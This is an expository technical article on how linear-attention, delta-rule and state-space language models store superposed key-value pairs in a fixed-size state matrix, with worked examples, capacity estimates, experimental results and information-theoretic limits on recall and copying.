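# Superposed key-value memories in the fixed-size state of recurrent language models

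## How a recurrent layer keeps many key-value pairs in one matrix

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, using a record of the tokens it has already read. A Transformer, the dominant design since 2017, keeps a separate entry for every earlier token, so its record grows with the text. A recurrent language model instead updates a fixed-size record at every token. Linear-attention, delta-rule and state-space models all work this way. In most current versions, the record is a matrix called the state (S), and the layer stores what it reads as pairs of vectors, all summed into that one matrix.

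Summing the key-value pairs into one matrix keeps memory use constant however long the text gets. But all the pairs occupy the same cells, so reading one also retrieves parts of the others. The arithmetic of this sum determines how many pairs a state can hold and how far anyone can trace a result back to particular earlier tokens.

### From a list of pairs to a sum

An attention layer uses learned linear maps to turn each token into three vectors, a key (k), a value (v) and a query (q). The layer stores the value under the key and uses the query to read stored values back. A key and its value form a pair, or association, and n is the number of pairs stored. A layer usually runs several of these mechanisms, called heads, in parallel.

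Softmax attention, the kind in an ordinary Transformer, compares the current query with every key so far and averages the values:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j)}$$

*V-CoLA* (Jiang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compressing image tokens, describes this as a memory in which every token stays independently addressable. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these designs, the number of query-key comparisons grows with the square of the prompt length, and the cache of keys and values grows in proportion to the text.

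Linear attention drops the exponential. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, spell out why this matters. Without the softmax, the output is a plain sum of values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query. The query is then a common factor, and the layer can add up everything else before the query arrives. What it adds up is the outer product $k v^\top$ of each pair, a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of the key times the b-th number of the value. This gives an update and a readout:

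$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

Starting from an empty state, $S_t$ is the sum of $k_i v_i^\top$ over all tokens up to t. Putting that sum into the readout gives

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i\, (k_i^\top q_t) = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Sieberling, Runwal et al. (2026) write the equations in this form in *Triadic Linear Attention*. Schlag et al. and Jiang et al. use the transposed matrix, which only changes the order of the factors. Superposition here means storing many pairs as a sum in one matrix.

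The coefficient $q_t \cdot k_i$ replaces the softmax weight, but it can be negative, and the coefficients need not add up to one. The linear Transformer of 2020 normalised them by passing keys and queries through a feature map and dividing by a running sum of the mapped keys. Schlag and colleagues point out that a running sum of positive numbers keeps growing and may make the layer unstable. Later layers often omit this sum and normalise the output or the keys instead.

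Each head's state is a matrix with $d_k$ rows and $d_v$ columns, where $d_k$ and $d_v$ are the lengths of its keys and values. The state size (M) is the number of entries in one layer's state, $d_k$ times $d_v$ summed over heads, and does not depend on n. During training, implementations usually cut the text into chunks, compute the dot products inside each chunk all at once, and carry only the state from one chunk to the next. This gives the same result as stepping through the recurrence token by token.

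### Two pairs in a two-by-two matrix

Take two-dimensional keys at right angles, $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0, 1)$, with values $v_1 = (2, 1)$ and $v_2 = (-1, 2)$. The first outer product fills the top row of the matrix and the second fills the bottom row:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Reading with $q = k_1$ returns (2, 1), and reading with $q = k_2$ returns (−1, 2). Both results are exact because each query's dot product is 1 with the matching key and 0 with the other.

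Now tilt the second key towards the first, to $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. It still has length one, but its dot product with $k_1$ is 0.6. The state becomes

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 2.2 \\ -0.8 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

and reading with $k_1$ returns (1.4, 2.2), which is $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$. The extra $0.6\,v_2$ is crosstalk, the part of a readout that comes from pairs other than the one asked for. A model that only has to choose between the two values would still get this one right: the dot product of the readout with $v_1$ is 5, and with $v_2$ it is 3. The readout is wrong as a vector and good enough as a choice.

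The matrix has still lost no information. The query (1, −0.75) has a dot product of one with $k_1$ and zero with the tilted $k_2$, so it reads back (2, 1) exactly. Sieberling and colleagues state that, in general, a lossless readout needs a query orthogonal to the keys of all the other pairs, and that every other value interferes in proportion to the overlap between its key and the query. Crosstalk therefore depends on the query as well as on what the layer has written. With a third key in two dimensions, no such query exists, because only the zero vector is orthogonal to two different directions in a plane.

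Softmax attention also blends values. For the tilted keys and $q = k_1$, it puts weight 0.60 on the right value and 0.40 on the wrong one. Making the query ten times longer changes the weights to 0.98 and 0.02, because the exponential magnifies the gap between the two dot products. In linear attention, a longer query multiplies the right value and the crosstalk by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Reducing the relative crosstalk requires well-separated keys, better queries, or the removal of old content.

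### The forget gate

The bluntest way to remove old content is a forget gate, a factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the old state before the layer writes a new pair:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

Written out as a sum over tokens, each value now carries every gate that came after it:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t \cdot k_i) \Big( \prod_{j=i+1}^{t} \alpha_j \Big) v_i$$

A gate of 0.99 at every token sounds mild. It leaves 37% of a pair after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000.

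In the tilted example, applying a gate of 0.5 just before the second write halves the contribution of $v_1$ to the readout for $k_1$. The readout becomes (0.4, 1.7), and its dot products are now 2.5 with $v_1$ and 3 with $v_2$, so it matches the wrong value. The second pair's readout is cleaner than before because the gate also halves the crosstalk from the first pair. The gate thus makes new pairs easier to read by weakening old ones, and a scalar gate weakens all old pairs by the same factor.

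Tan and colleagues sort the designs by what sets the gate and how finely it acts. The linear Transformer (2020) has no gate. RetNet (2023) gives each head a fixed decay factor, so different heads cover histories of different lengths. Gated DeltaNet (2024) computes one factor per head from the current token. Gated linear attention (GLA) and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) compute a separate factor for each row of the state, so some key directions fade while others last. Gated DeltaNet and KDA also apply the delta rule, an update that writes only the difference between the new value and what the state already returns for that key.

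### State-space models in the same terms

State-space models come from the mathematics of dynamical systems and use different notation. The basic layer keeps a hidden state h, updates it as $h_t = \bar{A} h_{t-1} + \bar{B} x_t$ for an input x, and reads it as $C h_t$. Unrolling this recurrence gives the input at token i a coefficient of $C \bar{A}^{t-i} \bar{B}$ in the output at token t. In early models such as S4, the three matrices were the same at every token, so this coefficient depends only on how long ago the token came, which in key-value terms means that every token is stored under the same key.

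Mamba changed that by computing B, C and a step size $\Delta_t$ from the current token. Its successor Mamba-2 then restricts the transition to a single number $a_t$ per head. With S for the state and o for the readout, the update that Tan and colleagues give for it is

$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + b_t u_t^\top$$

and the layer reads the state as $o_t = S_t^\top c_t$.

This is gated linear attention in different notation. The vector b (from B) is the key used for writing, c (from C) is the query used for reading, the projected input u is the value, and $a_t$ is the forget gate. For example, the second token's input enters the fourth readout with the weight $(c_4 \cdot b_2)\, a_3 a_4$, where the dot product measures the match between query and key, and $a_3 a_4$ applies two steps of decay.

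The match is exact for Mamba-2 because one number multiplies a head's entire state. In the first Mamba, B, C and the input have the same roles, but the decay differs between entries of the state, so it can't be factored out of the sum as a single number. Mamba has in turn influenced Gated DeltaNet. According to PAIML's *Qwen3.5 Hybrid Attention Architecture*, third-party software documentation for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, the Gated DeltaNet layers in those models compute the forget gate as the exponential of a learned negative number times a positive quantity that depends on the token. Mamba's $\exp(\Delta_t A)$ has the same form, with the step size as the positive quantity.

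### Older than the Transformer

The matrix of summed outer products is decades older than language models. Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each described such a correlation-matrix memory in 1972, and Schlag and colleagues trace the idea from Karl Steinbuch's work of 1961 to the Hopfield network of 1982. In 1990 Paul Smolensky used the same construction to store symbolic structures, binding each "filler" to a "role" by an outer product and summing the results. He also proved theorems about crosstalk and retrieval error.

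In all these systems, people fixed the storage rule in advance and supplied the patterns. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's fast-weight programmers of 1991 to 1993, a "slow" network generated the patterns instead. At each step it produced two vectors and added their outer product to the weight matrix of a second, "fast" network, which then processed the input. Gradient descent trained the slow network's ordinary weights, so it learned what to store and under which key.

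Schlag and colleagues showed in 2021 that the 1991 fast weight update is equivalent to self-attention without the softmax if its nonlinear activation function is removed and the state is read with a separate query vector. The trained maps that produce keys, values and queries are the slow weights, and the state is the fast weight matrix. The result differs from the linear Transformers of 2020 only in normalisation. Older findings about associative memories therefore apply to these models, including the limit on how many keys can stay orthogonal, which is the dimension $d_k$.

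### Where these layers run today

Most released models with recurrent layers are hybrids, meaning that they also have softmax attention layers. A comparison by Sieberling and colleagues suggests why. They trained a pure Gated DeltaNet model and a Transformer with about 380 million parameters each. The recurrent model's state takes 6.3 MB at any input length, while the Transformer's cache takes 12.6 MB per thousand tokens. The two predict Wikipedia text almost equally well, with perplexities (a measure of prediction error) of 11.25 and 11.11. On six tasks that require recalling details from the input, the recurrent model averages 26.2% and the Transformer 41.6%. The gap in recall could come from the size of the state or from how the model is trained to use it, but adding some attention layers is an obvious remedy in either case.

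Tan and colleagues list 27 model releases from 2026, up to 22 September, whose attention design is public. Nine of them contain recurrent layers, by a count of their table, and all nine are hybrids. The list is curated and takes no account of market share. Some recent entries:

| Model | Release | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | Mamba | full attention |
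| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Gated DeltaNet, 3 of every 4 | full attention, 1 of every 4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | KDA, 3 of every 4 | attention with a compressed cache, 1 of every 4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | KDA, 34 layers | sparse attention, 11 layers |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | August 2026 | Gated DeltaNet, 3 of every 4 | full attention, 1 of every 4 |

Kimi Linear, an earlier model in the Kimi family, combines the same two kinds of layer as Kimi K3. According to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), each attention layer in Kimi Linear stores a vector of 576 numbers for every token, while each KDA layer stores only its fixed-size state and a short window of recent inputs for a small convolution. MiniMax used seven linear-attention layers for each softmax layer in its 2025 models MiniMax-01 and MiniMax-M1, but returned to full attention in MiniMax-M2.

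Qwen's model card for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 lists 40 layers, 30 of them Gated DeltaNet. Each Gated DeltaNet layer has 32 value heads, 16 query and key heads, and a head dimension of 128. According to PAIML, the state has one 128-by-128 matrix per value head, so M is 32 × 128 × 128, or 524,288 numbers per layer. A full-attention layer in the same model has two key-value heads of dimension 256, so it stores 1,024 numbers per token. Its cache reaches the size of the recurrent layer's state at 512 tokens and is about 195 times as large at 100,000 tokens.

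With 32 value heads and 16 key heads, two value heads share each key. The largest open Qwen model, released on 12 August 2026, has 128 value heads, according to Qwen's model card, but still has 16 query and key heads and a head dimension of 128. Eight value heads therefore share each key, and M holds about 2.1 million numbers per layer, four times as many as in the smaller model. This increase comes entirely from the additional value heads, and the number of key directions in a layer is the same.

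## Estimating how many pairs a state can hold

The number of pairs a layer can hold depends on what counts as holding a pair, and so does whether extra value heads under the same keys increase that number. A strict definition requires the readout to equal the stored value exactly. A looser one requires only that the right value score highest among the V candidates. A 128-by-128 state can hold at most 128 pairs by the strict definition and nearly 1,000 by the looser one when V is 4,096. Papers can therefore report capacities that differ eightfold because they define the term differently, even if their mathematics is consistent.

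### Exact capacity

Exact capacity is the number of pairs whose values a query can read back without error. To get exactly $v_1$ from the plain sum, whatever the values are, a query $q$ needs a dot product of 1 with $k_1$ and 0 with every other key.

If $k_1$ is a linear combination of the other keys, no such query exists, because any vector perpendicular to all the other keys is also perpendicular to $k_1$. Otherwise, $k_1$ has a nonzero part $p$ perpendicular to all the other keys, and $q = p / \|p\|^2$ works. For the tilted keys of the two-by-two example, this formula gives $(1, -0.75)$, the query that read back $(2, 1)$ exactly. So all $n$ pairs can be read without error only if the keys are linearly independent, and a space of $d_k$ dimensions contains at most $d_k$ linearly independent vectors.

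Changing how the matrix is filled can't raise this limit. Suppose some matrix $S$ returns the right value for every key, so that $S^\top k_i = v_i$, and suppose $k_1 = \sum_{i \ge 2} c_i k_i$. Then $v_1 = S^\top k_1 = \sum_{i \ge 2} c_i v_i$, so the other pairs determine $v_1$.

Neither argument depends on the value length $d_v$. Value heads that share their keys and store the same tokens act like one head with a longer value, so adding more of them leaves the exact capacity at $d_k$. Heads with their own keys can each store a different set of $d_k$ pairs.

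### Crosstalk with random keys

The query (1, −0.75) depends on both stored keys. A recurrent layer normally computes its query without a list of the other keys in the state, so the query is close to the key itself and the value it retrieves contains some crosstalk.

To estimate how much, let the keys and values be random vectors of length one, all independent. Reading with $q = k_1$ returns

$$o = v_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} (k_1 \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

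The first term is the signal, with power (squared length) 1. The dot product of two random unit vectors averages zero. Its square averages $1/d_k$, because the squares of a unit vector's $d_k$ coordinates add up to one and no coordinate is favoured. When the sum is squared, the products of different values average out to zero, which leaves n − 1 terms of $1/d_k$ each:

$$\frac{\text{noise power}}{\text{signal power}} = \frac{n-1}{d_k} \approx \frac{n}{d_k}$$

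Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, get the same ratio for Gaussian keys and values. They conclude that reliable recall needs n to be no larger than about $d_k$. With 64-dimensional keys and 64 pairs, the crosstalk is already as strong as the value itself. This limit is reasonable for a layer whose later computation uses the whole readout vector, but much too pessimistic for a model that only has to pick the right answer from a list.

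### From a noisy readout to a correct choice

A model usually turns a readout into a choice by taking its dot product with each candidate value and picking the highest score. The crosstalk has total power $n/d_k$, but it points in a random direction among $d_v$ dimensions, and a candidate's score only picks up the part that lies along that candidate. This part has power $n/(d_k d_v)$, so each score carries noise with a standard deviation of

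$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n}{d_k d_v}}$$

The right candidate scores about 1 plus noise, and each wrong one scores about 0 plus noise. What matters is the largest of the wrong scores. The chance that a Gaussian variable exceeds x standard deviations shrinks roughly like $e^{-x^2/2}$. Among V candidates, the largest score therefore lies near the x at which $V e^{-x^2/2} = 1$, which is $x = \sqrt{2 \ln V}$. The right candidate wins if its own noise does not pull it below $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln V}$, and the probability of this is

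$$P(\text{right choice}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_k d_v}{n}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Half the queries succeed when the two square roots are equal:

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{d_k d_v}{2 \ln V}$$

For one head, $M$ equals $d_k d_v$. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for a simplified Mamba layer and tests it on trained ones.

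For a 64-by-64 state and 4,096 candidates, M is also 4,096, 2 ln V is 16.6, and half the queries succeed at about 246 pairs. The crosstalk there has nearly four times the power of the signal. For 99% of the queries to succeed, the difference inside Φ has to be 2.33, which lowers n to about 100. A 128-by-128 state has four times the entries, so both pair counts quadruple, to about 985 and 400. A rule of thumb from recall tests on trained models, M/32 pairs, falls between the two counts for both state sizes.

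The value length now matters as much as the key length. Doubling the number of value heads under the same keys doubles the estimate, provided that the values and candidates differ along the added dimensions. The number of candidates, V, matters far less. Squaring V from 4,096 to 16 million doubles ln V and so halves the number of pairs.

At realistic sizes, $\sqrt{2 \ln V}$ somewhat overstates the largest wrong score. Koren and colleagues include a correction in their derivation that lowers it from 4.08 to 3.51 for 4,096 candidates, which raises the half-way point by about a third. A second correction lowers the half-way point, because a wrong candidate is not quite perpendicular to the right value, and this overlap adds as much noise as about $d_k$ more pairs. With both corrections, the half-way points are about 270 and 1,200.

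The estimates above assume that the layer never forgets. With a forget gate of 0.99 and one new pair per step, the faded older pairs together make as much noise as 50 fresh ones, however long the text gets. But a pair that is $a$ steps old keeps only $0.99^a$ of its original strength. By the uncorrected estimate, a 64-by-64 state then gives correct answers to half the queries for pairs about 79 steps old, and to fewer for older pairs. For a 128-by-128 state, that age is 148 steps. Making the state four times as large less than doubles the age because the signal decays exponentially.

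### Retrieving all the pairs at once

The half-way point describes an average query on one particular matrix, the plain sum. A stricter question is how many pairs any matrix at all could retrieve without a single mistake. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, answer it for a d-by-d matrix with random Gaussian keys and values, where the n stored values are themselves the candidates. As n and d grow, the dividing line is

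$$d^2 = 2\, n \ln n$$

If $d^2$ exceeds this by any fixed percentage, some matrix almost certainly gives every key its right value, but if it falls short by a fixed percentage, almost certainly no matrix does, however it is chosen. For random keys and values and a linear readout, the theorem therefore limits every update rule, including the delta rule.

The proof of impossibility starts from the fact that a matrix S retrieves everything only if $k_i^\top S (v_i - v_j)$ is positive for every key i and every wrong value j. If some positive weights make the weighted sum of the matrices $k_i (v_i - v_j)^\top$ zero, then the same weighted sum of the quantities $k_i^\top S (v_i - v_j)$ is zero for any S. They therefore can't all be positive, so no S retrieves everything. Barnfield and colleagues construct such weights whenever $d^2$ is below the threshold.

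The proof of the positive half of the theorem stores a plain sum in most of the coordinates and lists the keys whose correct value loses to another value or wins by too small a margin. It then writes only those pairs a second time, in a small reserved block of coordinates, each with a weight that makes up its shortfall.

The plain sum on its own needs a larger state, $d^2 > 8\, n \ln n$, to retrieve every pair. With n candidates and $\sigma = \sqrt{n}/d$, the largest wrong score for a given key is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. A typical right score is near 1, and it exceeds the largest wrong score when $d^2 > 2\, n \ln n$. But retrieval has to succeed for all n keys, and the lowest of the n right scores is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ below 1. The condition becomes $1 > 2\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, and squaring the extra factor of two raises the constant from 2 to 8. When $d^2$ is between $2\,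 n \ln n$ and $8\, n \ln n$, the plain sum retrieves nearly all the pairs and misses a few.

*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026), parallel work by a separate group, reaches the same two constants using methods from statistical physics, on a version of the problem in which each key has its own separate set of wrong answers. The paper also shows that the best matrix gains its advantage over the plain sum by concentrating the right scores just above the largest wrong score, so that few are much higher than they need to be. In the plain sum, the right scores scatter as widely as the wrong ones.

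Both papers find that these thresholds are inaccurate for small matrices. Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices by gradient descent and stored more pairs than the limiting formula allows. They attribute this to corrections that shrink only in proportion to 1/ln n, apart from even slower factors. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that the threshold is closer to $d^2 = n(2 \ln n - 3 \ln\ln n)$. A fit to their simulations gave a slope of −2.97, close to the predicted −3. For d = 64, the correction would raise the limit from about 350 pairs to about 570 if the remaining terms were negligible. The formula $d^2 = 2\,n \ln n$ therefore underestimates the limit at the head sizes of current models.

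The counts for the two example states, from the leading formulas without corrections:

| What has to come out right | Candidates | 64 × 64 state | 128 × 128 state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| every value exactly, with independent keys | any number | 64 | 128 |
| 99% of choices, plain sum | 4,096 | 100 | 400 |
| half of choices, plain sum | 4,096 | 246 | 985 |
| all n choices, plain sum | the n stored values | 109 | 350 |
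| all n choices, best matrix | the n stored values | 350 | 1,160 |

Doubling both dimensions of the state doubles the exact capacity and roughly quadruples every top-1 count at a fixed number of candidates, so the gap between the two kinds of capacity widens as heads get larger. With very short values, the exact capacity is the larger of the two. If $d_v$ is below 2 ln V, which is 17 here, the plain sum gets half its choices wrong before the number of pairs reaches $d_k$.

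### How well trained Mamba models follow the formula

Koren and colleagues tested the recall formula on two synthetic tasks. In associative recall, the input lists random key-value pairs and ends with one key, whose value the model must produce. In multi-query associative recall (MQAR), the model must produce the values for several keys in a row. The theory covers a single Mamba layer without gating, nonlinearities, normalisation or decay, which reduces the layer to a short convolution followed by linear attention. The convolution spans two tokens and combines each key with the value that follows it. When the researchers removed the convolution from such a layer, recall failed completely.

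The formula they compare with experiments is

$$P \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{M}{a\,n + d_k}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

where a is 1 for a single query and about 5/4 for MQAR. When n is much larger than $d_k$ and a is 1, it reduces to the simple version, $\Phi(\sqrt{M/n} - \sqrt{2 \ln V})$. M needs some care here. The actual state has twice as many numbers as the formula counts, because the convolution's output contains both the current token and the one before. Half of the state therefore stores each key under itself, which is no use for recall, and M in the formula means the other half.

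The factor 5/4 comes from the random tokens that MQAR uses to pad the part with the queries. About a quarter of the pairs of neighbouring tokens there happen to look like a key followed by a value. The layer writes these accidental pairs into the state too, and halfway through the queries they amount to an extra n/4 pairs.

Training helps with a similar problem in the list, where every value token is followed by the next pair's key. A layer with random weights stores these meaningless value-key pairs too, so it has a = 2 even for a single query. Trained layers learn nearly perpendicular directions for key tokens and value tokens, so the meaningless pairs barely affect the readout and a falls to 1.

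The derivation also assumes that keys do not repeat, that embeddings otherwise overlap like random vectors, and that crosstalk is Gaussian. To test the derivation, the researchers trained models across a grid of embedding and state sizes, using 16 pairs and a vocabulary of 1,024. The linear models' accuracies fall on the predicted curve when plotted against the single quantity $\sqrt{M/(a n + d_k)}$. The paper reports the best of several training runs for each grid point, so the match shows what a layer of that size can do, and an ordinary run may do worse.

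This small test also shows that exact capacity can be out of reach in practice. For a square state, the formula predicts that the model gets half the MQAR answers wrong at about $d_k = d_v = 25$. Sixteen pairs are well within the exact limit at that size, since sixteen random keys in 25 dimensions are linearly independent and error-free queries for them therefore exist. But the layer has to use the same key vectors for every list, and 512 possible keys cannot all be perpendicular in 25 dimensions.

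A larger test used $d_k = 75$ and $d_v = 150$, with vocabularies of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and 250 to 1,000 pairs. For 250 pairs, the formula predicts that accuracy falls from about 95% at the smallest vocabulary to 77% at the largest. Measured accuracy falls faster than predicted as the vocabulary grows. After conversion to the formula's scale, the slopes are between 1.18 and 1.56 instead of the predicted 1, so the formula's dependence on the vocabulary size $V$ has the right form but is too weak.

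The full Mamba layer, with its gates and nonlinearities, follows a curve of the same shape if a is about 5/8, half the linear value, which means it holds roughly twice as many pairs as the linear version. Koren and colleagues chose this value by hand, so the result supports the shape of the law for real Mamba layers but doesn't explain the value of a.

For a simplified model with Λ layers, the formula has $\Lambda M$ in the numerator and $\Lambda d_k$ in place of $d_k$. This would be expected if every layer stored all the pairs under differently compressed keys and the readouts were summed, since the signal would grow by a factor of Λ and independent crosstalk only by $\sqrt{\Lambda}$. In the experiments, accuracy depended on depth and key length only through their product. One layer with 12-dimensional keys, two with 6, three with 4 and four with 3 all reached an accuracy of about 0.38.

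How splitting a layer into heads affects recall depends on which vectors the heads share. With the overall dimensions fixed, heads that share keys and queries but have their own values, as in Mamba-2, recall exactly as well as a single head. Heads that share values recall no better than a single head, and they did worse in the experiments. Giving every head its own keys, queries and values improves recall because it enlarges the effective state, but it also adds trained parameters.

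There is less evidence from language models. Koren and colleagues gave pretrained Mamba-2 models, from 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, lists of random eight-letter keys with five-digit values. Accuracy fell as the lists grew longer at every model size. The largest model retained the most, but among the smaller models, larger ones did not consistently retain more. These results agree with the trend the formula predicts but do not test its numerical estimates.

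### What feature maps gain

Longer keys reduce crosstalk and raise the exact limit, and a layer can lengthen its keys without a larger learned projection. It passes every key and query through a fixed function φ, called a feature map, and stores $\phi(k)\, v^\top$. The match between query and key is then $\kappa(q, k) = \phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$, and Zhong and colleagues generalise the crosstalk ratio accordingly:

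$$\frac{\text{noise power}}{\text{signal power}} \approx n\, \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa(k_j, k_i)^2\big]}{\kappa(k_i, k_i)^2}$$

One possible map lists all products of two entries of the key, scaled so that κ is the squared dot product. A 64-dimensional key has 2,080 distinct products. For random unit keys, a typical overlap of 1/8 becomes 1/64, and the ratio drops from n/64 to about n/1,400. That is a 22-fold reduction, but the state has grown 32-fold, from 64 rows to 2,080. Keys drawn at random with 2,080 entries would have done slightly better, with a ratio of n/2,080. The gain comes from the larger state, which stores somewhat fewer pairs per number at a given ratio.

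Softmax attention is the extreme case, because its exponential equals a feature map with infinitely many entries, which hold products of every order. With the usual scaling of the dot product, Zhong and colleagues put the crosstalk-to-signal ratio at about $n / e^{2\sqrt{d_k} - 2}$. For 64-dimensional keys, crosstalk would match the signal only at about 1.2 million pairs. They report that limited numerical precision effectively cuts off the products around the seventh or eighth order. Even so, a state with all products up to the seventh order would need about 1.3 billion rows. Softmax attention achieves this low crosstalk without building that matrix, because it keeps every key and computes the exponential afresh for each query.

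Some maps increase crosstalk. Zhong and colleagues show that setting negative dot products to zero halves the crosstalk ratio, to $n/(2 d_k)$. This only works where the individual keys are still available, and a recurrent layer can't separate the dot products inside its sum. It can instead set the negative entries of each key and query to zero. But then no key has negative entries, so two random keys have an average cosine of 1/π, or about 0.32, and the crosstalk ratio can't fall below about n/10, however many dimensions the keys have.

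### Why correlated keys do worse

The same problem arises whenever keys resemble each other. For unit-length keys and random values, the ratio is n times the average squared cosine between two keys. That average is $1/d_k$ when the keys point in random directions, and larger when many keys share a direction. The inverse of the average acts as an effective key dimension, which can replace $d_k$ in the crosstalk and top-1 estimates.

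The effective dimension of the keys can be much smaller than their actual dimension. Suppose half the power of every 64-dimensional key lies along one common axis and the other half spreads evenly over the remaining 63. The average squared cosine between keys is 0.25 + 0.25/63, so the effective dimension, its reciprocal, is 3.9. The estimate for a 64-by-64 state with 4,096 candidates then falls from 246 pairs to about 15, although M and the exact limit of 64 are unchanged. Correlated values also reduce capacity, because crosstalk concentrates in fewer directions and the candidates are harder to tell apart.

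Much of this loss comes from how the layer writes and reads. Giorlandino and colleagues point out that, for Gaussian keys and values with full-rank correlations, the best matrix has the same threshold as it does for uncorrelated ones. The best matrix can stretch the directions in which keys vary little and shrink the ones they share. A trained layer could do something similar, because its key and query projections can learn to cancel correlations found in all texts.

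Fixed projections can't adapt to whichever keys are close together in a particular text, such as a list of nearly identical product codes. Cancelling a strong correlation also amplifies weak directions and any rounding error in them. If the keys have no component in some directions, the correlation lacks full rank and the argument of Giorlandino and colleagues doesn't apply. The random-key formulas are therefore a sensible first estimate for a layer whose keys are well spread, but they usually overestimate how many pairs the state can hold otherwise.

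## Finding the limits that no fixed-size state can pass

The pair counts so far apply to layers in which a query reads the state by a matrix product. A layer with a nonlinear readout, or one that packs several values into the digits of a single number, could exceed them. Another limit holds for every update rule and readout because it depends only on the number of bits in the state.

### Counting states and texts

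A state of M numbers with b bits each can take at most $2^{bM}$ different values. If every token is one of V candidates, there are $V^L$ different texts of L tokens. When there are more texts than states, at least two texts leave the model in the same state, and the model then answers every later question about them identically. A three-bit state, for example, has eight values, but there are sixteen strings of four letters made from a and b. To keep all texts of length L apart, a state needs

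$$bM \ge L \log_2 V$$

In a model with several recurrent layers, M must include the states of all layers. The argument depends on finite precision, because a single real number with unlimited digits could store any text. The argument doesn't limit the model's trained parameters or how long an update takes.

### The copying theorem

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turn this count into a theorem about copying. The model reads L tokens drawn uniformly at random, then a marker, and must write out the whole text. It computes the first output token from its state, reads that token back in, updates the state, and continues in this way. Every output token is therefore a function of the state at the marker. Each state leads to a single output string, so at most $2^{bM}$ of the $V^L$ equally likely texts can come out right:

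$$P(\text{exact copy}) \le \frac{2^{bM}}{V^L}$$

Each bit the state is short halves the best possible success rate, so a state that is 10 bits short can correctly copy at most one text in 1,024. Choosing output tokens at random does not raise this limit, because the limit holds for each outcome of the random choices. A copy with even one wrong token counts as a failure, so the theorem does not rule out copies with a few errors.

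The same reasoning covers models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. *RNNs are not Transformers (yet)*, a 2025 paper by Wen, Dang and Lyu, identifies in-context retrieval as the key bottleneck. Intermediate steps can't remove that bottleneck for a purely recurrent model, because the model computes them from its state at the end of the text. It can use the steps to rework information still in that state, but not to recover information the state has lost.

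### Recalling a single value

Even when a question about a text needs only one value back, a much smaller state is not enough if the question comes last. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, starting from a standard problem in communication theory. Alice has a string of n bits, and Bob has a position i. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob must then name the i-th bit. For Bob to be right with probability at least 2/3, the message length must grow in proportion to n.

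Alice could use a recurrent model to write her message. She turns her string into n pairs, with the position as the key and the bit as the value. She then runs the model over the pairs and sends Bob the final state. Bob feeds in key i and reads off the answer. If the model solved associative recall with a state whose size in bits grew more slowly than n, Alice's message would be shorter than the communication theorem permits.

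Allowing errors reduces the number of bits the state needs, but that number still grows linearly with n. If Bob can guess a random bit with probability p, the message contains at least $1 - h(p)$ bits of information about it, where $h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. The state therefore needs about 0.08n bits for an accuracy of two thirds and 0.53n for 90%.

The proof again requires entries of limited precision. Arora and colleagues apply it to Mamba and conclude that the layer's width plus its state dimension must grow with n. They seem to count the state of only one channel. The layer keeps a separate state vector for every channel, so the theorem only requires the product of width and state dimension to grow.

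Koren and colleagues use the product, and they extend the bound to values with more than two possibilities. Their lemma assumes n distinct keys, independent random values and a query that comes after all the pairs. Starting from the same final state, one could run the model once for every key and collect all n values, so the state must contain information about all of them:

$$bM \ge (1-\delta)\, n \log_2 V - 1$$

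Here δ is the probability that at least one answer in the list is wrong, because the proof applies Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of error to the information still missing, to the whole list of values at once. If δ is instead the share of single questions that the model gets wrong, the proof can apply the inequality to each value separately. The right-hand side then becomes $n[(1-\delta)\log_2 V - h(\delta)]$, which lowers the bound by at most one bit per pair.

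A 64-by-64 state of 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits. Specifying one of 4,096 candidate values takes 12 bits, so the state cannot recall more than 5,461 pairs without error. The plain sum gets half its choices wrong at 246 pairs. Both limits are proportional to M/ln V, where M is the number of entries in the state and V is the number of candidates, which is why Koren and colleagues call the scaling essentially optimal. However, the first limit is larger by a factor of $2b \ln 2$, where b is the number of bits per entry. At 16 bits, this factor is about 22.

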